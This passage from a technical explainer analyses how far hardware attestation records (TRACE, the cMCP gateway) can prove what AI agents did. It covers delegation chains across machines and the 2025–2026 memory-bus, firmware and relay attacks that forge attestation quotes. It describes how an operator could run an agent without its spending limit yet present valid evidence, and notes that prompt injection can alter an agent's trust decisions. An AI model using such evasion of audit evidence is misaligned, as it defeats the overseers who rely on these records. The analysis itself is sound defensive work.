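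| Appraisal | "affirming" and the verifier's address | Shows who judged the hardware evidence |
| Transparency | An address in a public registry | Shows when somebody registered the record |
| Confirmation key | A public key | Allows a check of the record's signature |

The sample record casts doubt on AgenTrust's claim that a checker can verify each field independently. It includes a hash of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic doesn't publish those weights. The operator would have to copy the hash from Anthropic, and neither the AMD chip nor the auditor could compare it with the model that answered. The sample's two dates also differ by a year, since its issue time corresponds to 23 June 2025 and its registry address contains 23 June 2026. This is harmless in an example, but in a real record it would suggest that somebody backdated the record or wrote it long before or after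 the event, so a checker should compare the two dates.

A gateway called cMCP produces these records. It handles calls in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the gateway hashes its own code, rules and configuration before it accepts any calls. On AMD and Intel machines, the resulting hash goes into the hardware report's field for outside data. The gateway then allows, blocks or redacts each call, adds the decision to a hash chain, and signs a TRACE record at the end of the session.

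In the invoice example, the rules could block any payment over 5,000 euros, and the agent couldn't change them. That is more than a start-up measurement of the agent can offer. But several settings affect what a valid record means:

- In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs a violation and forwards the call anyway, so a payment of 6,000 euros would go through.
- In software mode, the gateway signs records without any hardware evidence.
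- By default, the hardware evidence counts as fresh for 24 hours, so a record from 14:00 may depend on a measurement from the previous afternoon.

The newer version of the record lists each call's tool name, data class and the gateway's decision. For the invoice, it would show that the gateway allowed a call to the payment tool, but it wouldn't show the account number or the bank's answer. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, acknowledges in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026) that a record covers only the gateway, and lists attestation of the tool server as future work. His position gives the concession some weight. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, went much further in Infosecurity Magazine (2026), saying that general adoption of TRACE would let people prove what AI models and agents "actually did". The current record doesn't support this vendor's claim for anything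 that happens beyond the gateway.

Complete records became harder to assemble with the MCP release of 28 July 2026, which lets any request go to any copy of a server. As Siddique explains, there may then be no single component that handles the whole interaction. If two gateways share the invoice agent's calls, each gateway's record counts only the calls it handled, and an auditor who receives only one record might take "three calls" for the total. Siddique recommends producing evidence for each call, but the gateway produces one record per session unless the operator configures it otherwise.

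The announcements differ on the backers' roles. The Linux Foundation names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as joint developers, while TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. The foundation also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. According to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine, the foundation and OPAQUE have since removed every mention of the coalition, so it is unclear which group will do this work.

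As a sign of adoption, the Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads within ten weeks from PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. Automated test systems can download the same package many times a day, so downloads don't measure how many organisations use TRACE. The announcement quotes several backers but names no customer whose auditor has accepted a record. The software is still a developer preview. By late July its developers had tested the verifier against genuine AMD and Intel evidence, but not yet against genuine TPM evidence, which the company's laptop would produce.

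OPAQUE also has a commercial interest in how people check these records. Siddique proposes that producing the evidence stay free, while companies charge to act as the authority that confirms it, as certificate authorities do for websites. He concedes that this could concentrate trust again, and that the largest implementer may change the format to suit its own needs. An auditor can rely less on these companies by running the free verifier.

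### Chains of agents on different hardware

Suppose the manager asks agent A on the company's laptop to pay the invoice. A hands the task to agent B on a bookkeeping firm's AMD server, and B hands the payment to agent C on a payment firm's Intel server. The manager's phone checks A, A checks B, and B checks C.

The manager can draw conclusions about C only if the measurements cover the checks themselves. If A's measured code accepts only machines with measurement m_B, any machine that A accepted had loaded m_B. If the code behind m_B accepts only m_C, the manager can infer that C's machine had loaded m_C. But if B keeps its list of accepted measurements in an unmeasured file, the bookkeeping firm can add any machine to the list, and the manager learns nothing about C. The manager also learns nothing about C if B's language model decides which agents to trust, because a prompt injection could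 change that decision without changing m_B.

The evidence also gets older at each step. If each party accepts evidence up to 24 hours old, the measurement of C may be almost three days old when the manager relies on it. The parties may also apply different rules. B might accept a server with debugging switched on, which the company would have refused, and report to A that C passed.

The manager can avoid depending on these intermediate verdicts if C's own evidence travels back up the chain. One way would be to derive each nonce from the one before. The phone sends a nonce n to A, and then:

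- A sends B the nonce n_B = H(n || task for B)
- B sends C the nonce n_C = H(n_B || task for C)

C's machine includes n_C in its evidence. A verifier that the manager trusts recomputes n_C from n and the two tasks, and judges C by the company's own policy. The evidence from B and C would total about 35 kilobytes at the sizes in TrustMee's tests. The method requires B to reveal the task it gave to C, which a firm may not want to do. It also still shows only which code C's machine had loaded. Forough and colleagues treat the origin and freshness of results across several attested agents as properties that hold only under certain conditions and that no design guarantees in general.

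Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, approach the problem through permissions. Their proposal gives each agent a signed identity card that separately identifies its developer, code, operator and place of use. An agent that delegates a task can pass on only permissions that it has:

permissions of C ⊆ permissions of B ⊆ permissions of A

If agent A may pay at most 5,000 euros and limits B to 4,200, C can't obtain permission to pay 6,000, even if somebody misconfigures a later policy. This limits the damage from a bad link but doesn't show what C did within its limit. The agents' actions go into a hash chain signed with a key that the operating system's kernel protects, so an operator who controls the kernel could sign false entries. Zou and colleagues present a design without measurements and leave the proofs and tests to later papers.

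The auditor needs the messages between the agents to find out which agent changed an account number, and each message must be signed with a key that the sender's hardware evidence covers. If A's signed message to B contains the supplier's account and B's signed message to C contains a stranger's, the change happened at B. The bank's record shows which account received the 4,200 euros, however many agents handled the order.

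## When the hardware's signature can be forged: the memory-bus attacks of 2025

Every quote in such a chain can be trusted only if the machine's owner can't extract the private key that signs it. In 2025 researchers published three attacks on the protected memory of server processors: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys. An operator with such a key can sign false quotes that a verifier will accept.

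### Keys in encrypted memory

A server processor encrypts the memory of a TEE or confidential virtual machine, but the data travel to separate memory modules over the wires of the memory bus. In all three attacks, the researchers put a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and a memory module.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a trade-off Intel made to protect more memory. The older SGX design for PCs protected at most 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel dropped the checks against altered or replayed memory and switched to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt this memory directly but can recognise repeated values, and the repetitions can reveal a key while the processor is using it.

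The equipment for WireTap costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the equipment for Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven (2025). The processor generations in the table come from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
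| Intel processors | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Reads memory traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Reads memory traffic |
| Result | SGX attestation key extracted | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory | Key extracted from a fully trusted machine; forged SGX and TDX reports |

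Battering RAM came from the same team as BadRAM, a 2024 attack on AMD's protection. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, which Battering RAM's interposer bypassed. Intel says that either of the two 2025 attacks on DDR4 memory could expose attestation keys, among other assets.

TEE.fail has the most serious consequences for evidence. Chuang and colleagues extracted a Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies and a machine uses to certify its own attestation keys, from a machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning that it had passed Intel's checks. The researchers then created their own attestation keys and signed whatever reports they liked. Earlier work had put the cost of observing a memory bus at about $170,000, and companies that rely on TEEs had used such figures to argue that only a well-equipped laboratory could do it.

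The researchers also tested the forgeries on real software. They ran a language-model interface without any TEE, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation check because they used an attestation borrowed from a graphics processor in a different computer. They also showed that a malicious operator on BuilderNet, a system that processes millions of dollars a month for the Ethereum blockchain, could read secret settings and profit from other people's pending trades undetected.

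The result for AMD was narrower. On a server with a Zen 5 processor, Chuang and colleagues extracted an application's signing key from a confidential virtual machine, where OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, was using it. The poster reports no theft of AMD's own attestation key. But if an agent in such a virtual machine signed its action records with OpenSSL, an operator with a copy of the key could write and sign records outside the machine, while AMD's attestation of the machine stayed genuine.

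### An owner who attacks its own machine

Confidential computing was mainly designed to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the servers. Forough and colleagues count a compromised cloud operator among the main threats to an agent. An attacker at the operator might be a technician, who would have to reach the right server and install the interposer without a colleague noticing.

If the company in the invoice example runs its agent on its own server, the party whose honesty the audit is checking has physical access to the hardware and could take it apart over a weekend. It could also extract a key from a spare server with a valid certificate and leave the agent's machine untouched, because Chuang and colleagues could use their extracted key to sign forged data on any processor. The most expensive of the three set-ups costs less than the 4,200 euros on the invoice, and the company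 could use one extracted key to sign false evidence for every later payment.

The danger is smaller if the operator rents its server. The developer in Proof-of-Guardrail has no access to Amazon's data centres and would need help from somebody who does. None of these attacks was tried on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. On the laptop with a separate TPM chip, the attestation key stays inside the TPM, so reading the laptop's main memory shouldn't expose it. The owner could still try to interfere with the wires that carry measurements to the chip.

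### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel took the same position on all three attacks and did not plan to list the first two in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), NVIDIA also treats physical attacks as out of scope.

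Intel published the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, so the 2025 attacks should not have surprised anyone who had read the documentation. Intel also advises relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

This answer is adequate if somebody other than the operator guards the machine and the auditor can confirm it. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider can weigh the provider's guards, contracts and reputation. The answer isn't adequate for a quote from a server in the operator's own building, because the exclusion covers the attack that the auditor has to worry about, and the quote doesn't show where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain networks that admit any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is.

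### New attacks in 2026

Intel recommended one technical defence against Battering RAM, a cryptographic integrity mode on its newer server processors. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this mode doesn't solve the auditor's problem. Their interposer drops selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor reads old data, which still decrypt correctly, as if they were current. The parts cost $159 per device for a batch of ten, installation takes minutes, and the attack then runs entirely in software.

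The results depend on whose virtual machine the attacker wants to change:

| Target on an Intel TDX server | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's virtual machine | Attacker can read its memory | Mode prevents the tampering |
| The attacker's own virtual machine | Attacker can forge its launch measurement | Attacker can still forge it |

The stronger mode helps a cloud customer who fears a dishonest provider much more than it helps an auditor, because the company under audit owns the virtual machine. Without stealing a key, the company could start an agent that lacks the spending limit, overwrite its launch measurement with the approved agent's, and obtain a valid report.

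The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's protection and that Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models.

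Other attacks of 2026 need no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious server owner uses the motherboard's firmware to misroute memory traffic during start-up, so AMD's security processor never sets up its table of memory permissions. The server still reports a successful start. The attack worked every time on Zen 5 processors, and the researchers used it to pass off a malicious image as a trusted one. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes another software-only attack on the same internal connections that also yields valid attestation reports.

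AMD's SEV-SNP design explicitly treats the motherboard's firmware as untrusted, so Fabricked is within its scope, and AMD has issued updates. AMD also fixed StackWarp, a flaw that let a server's owner run code inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) dates the first updates to July 2025, six months before the researchers disclosed the flaw.

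### Genuine quotes about the wrong machine

A company can also mislead an auditor without forging anything, through what security researchers call a relay attack. The altered server that makes the payments forwards the auditor's nonce to an untouched server and passes back the genuine quote.

The obvious defence, known as attested TLS, is to tie the quote to the encrypted connection over which the phone receives it. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of seven ways to do this. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that none of them stopped a relay in which the client verifies a legitimate server and then encrypts its data for a malicious one. The flaw affected WhatsApp's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and is officially rated high severity. An IETF working group on attested connections is now including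 formal verification in its standards work.

Output-binding can help with evidence about a payment if a measured program computes the hash from the bank's reply and accepts no other data, because the untouched server then can't produce a quote for a payment it didn't make. It doesn't help if the company can have that server sign any hash it likes, as with an ordinary TPM.

### What each remedy can repair

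Firmware updates can fix flaws in firmware or in the processor's adjustable settings, such as Fabricked and StackWarp. A verifier can then require the updated version before accepting new evidence. But an update doesn't show whether earlier evidence is genuine, so an auditor examining a 2025 payment may have to treat an AMD report from that time with suspicion. The memory-bus attacks are harder to address. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

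The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocations will then reject the key's signatures. But somebody has to learn of the theft first. A company that stole the key from its own server won't report it, and the forged quotes look genuine. After the revocation, the auditor also has to decide which older quotes to trust. A quote that a verifier received before the theft is still sound, but perhaps only the company knows when the theft happened.

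Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from processors in trusted locations. Users could require a cloud provider to confirm that a machine is in its data centres, or keep a list of individual processors in places they consider secure. Several blockchain projects were already building both kinds of check. Intel similarly lets platform owners use their certificates during attestation to show which machines they control.

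A quote forged with a stolen Intel key can still be traced to the certificate of the processor that held the key. If the company steals the key from a server in its own office, checking the quote against a list of data-centre processors shows that it came from an unlisted machine. The list doesn't stop a relay, because the relayed quote comes from a listed processor. It also depends on trusting the people who keep the list and guard the data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an interposer could get into a server through data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery or access compelled by governments.

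Requiring evidence from two manufacturers can still fail, as the NVIDIA result shows. Without breaking NVIDIA's chip, the researchers forged the Intel evidence that should have tied the graphics processor to the right machine, and paired it with a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer. If each manufacturer's evidence had a 1% chance of being false and the two were independent, both would be false only 0.01% of the time. But they are hardly independent when one company owns both machines and can open them both up. The requirement gives more protection if the machines belong to different parties, for example if the company runs the agent on an Intel server and an outside firm repeats the check of the spending limit on an AMD server.

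An outside witness limits what a thief can do with a stolen attestation key, though it doesn't prevent the theft. If a verifier stored the quote and the record's hash at 14:01, someone who steals the key the following week can't replace those copies. Without such a witness, the company could use a stolen key to backdate a new record by signing a matching quote with any clock value.

### The invoice after the theft

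Suppose the company runs the invoice agent on its own Intel server and stole the attestation key a month before the payment. Its evidence then falls apart unevenly:

| Evidence for the payment of 4,200 euros | After the theft |
|---|---|
| Quote showing that the approved agent was loaded | Worthless, since the company can sign any measurement |
| Outcome's hash inside a quote | Worthless on its own, since the company can sign a new pair |
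| Log of tool calls from an attested gateway on that server | No better than an ordinary signed log |
| Bank's reply through a TEE proxy on that server | Worthless, since the company can forge the proxy's attestation |
| Manager's approval, signed on the manager's phone | Still valid, if the company can't use the phone's key |
| Count and hash that a witness received at 14:01 | Still show that nobody changed the record later |
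| Web Proof of the bank's reply, with an independent notary | Still valid |
| Receipt or account statement signed by the bank | Still valid |

The auditor can still use evidence from keys and storage that the company doesn't control to confirm which account received the money, how much the bank paid and whether the manager approved the payment. But the auditor no longer has reliable evidence of which agent sent the order, or whether the 5,000-euro limit was in force at the time. The bank's records can't show whether the limit was in force, because a payment of 4,200 euros would have been allowed with or without it.
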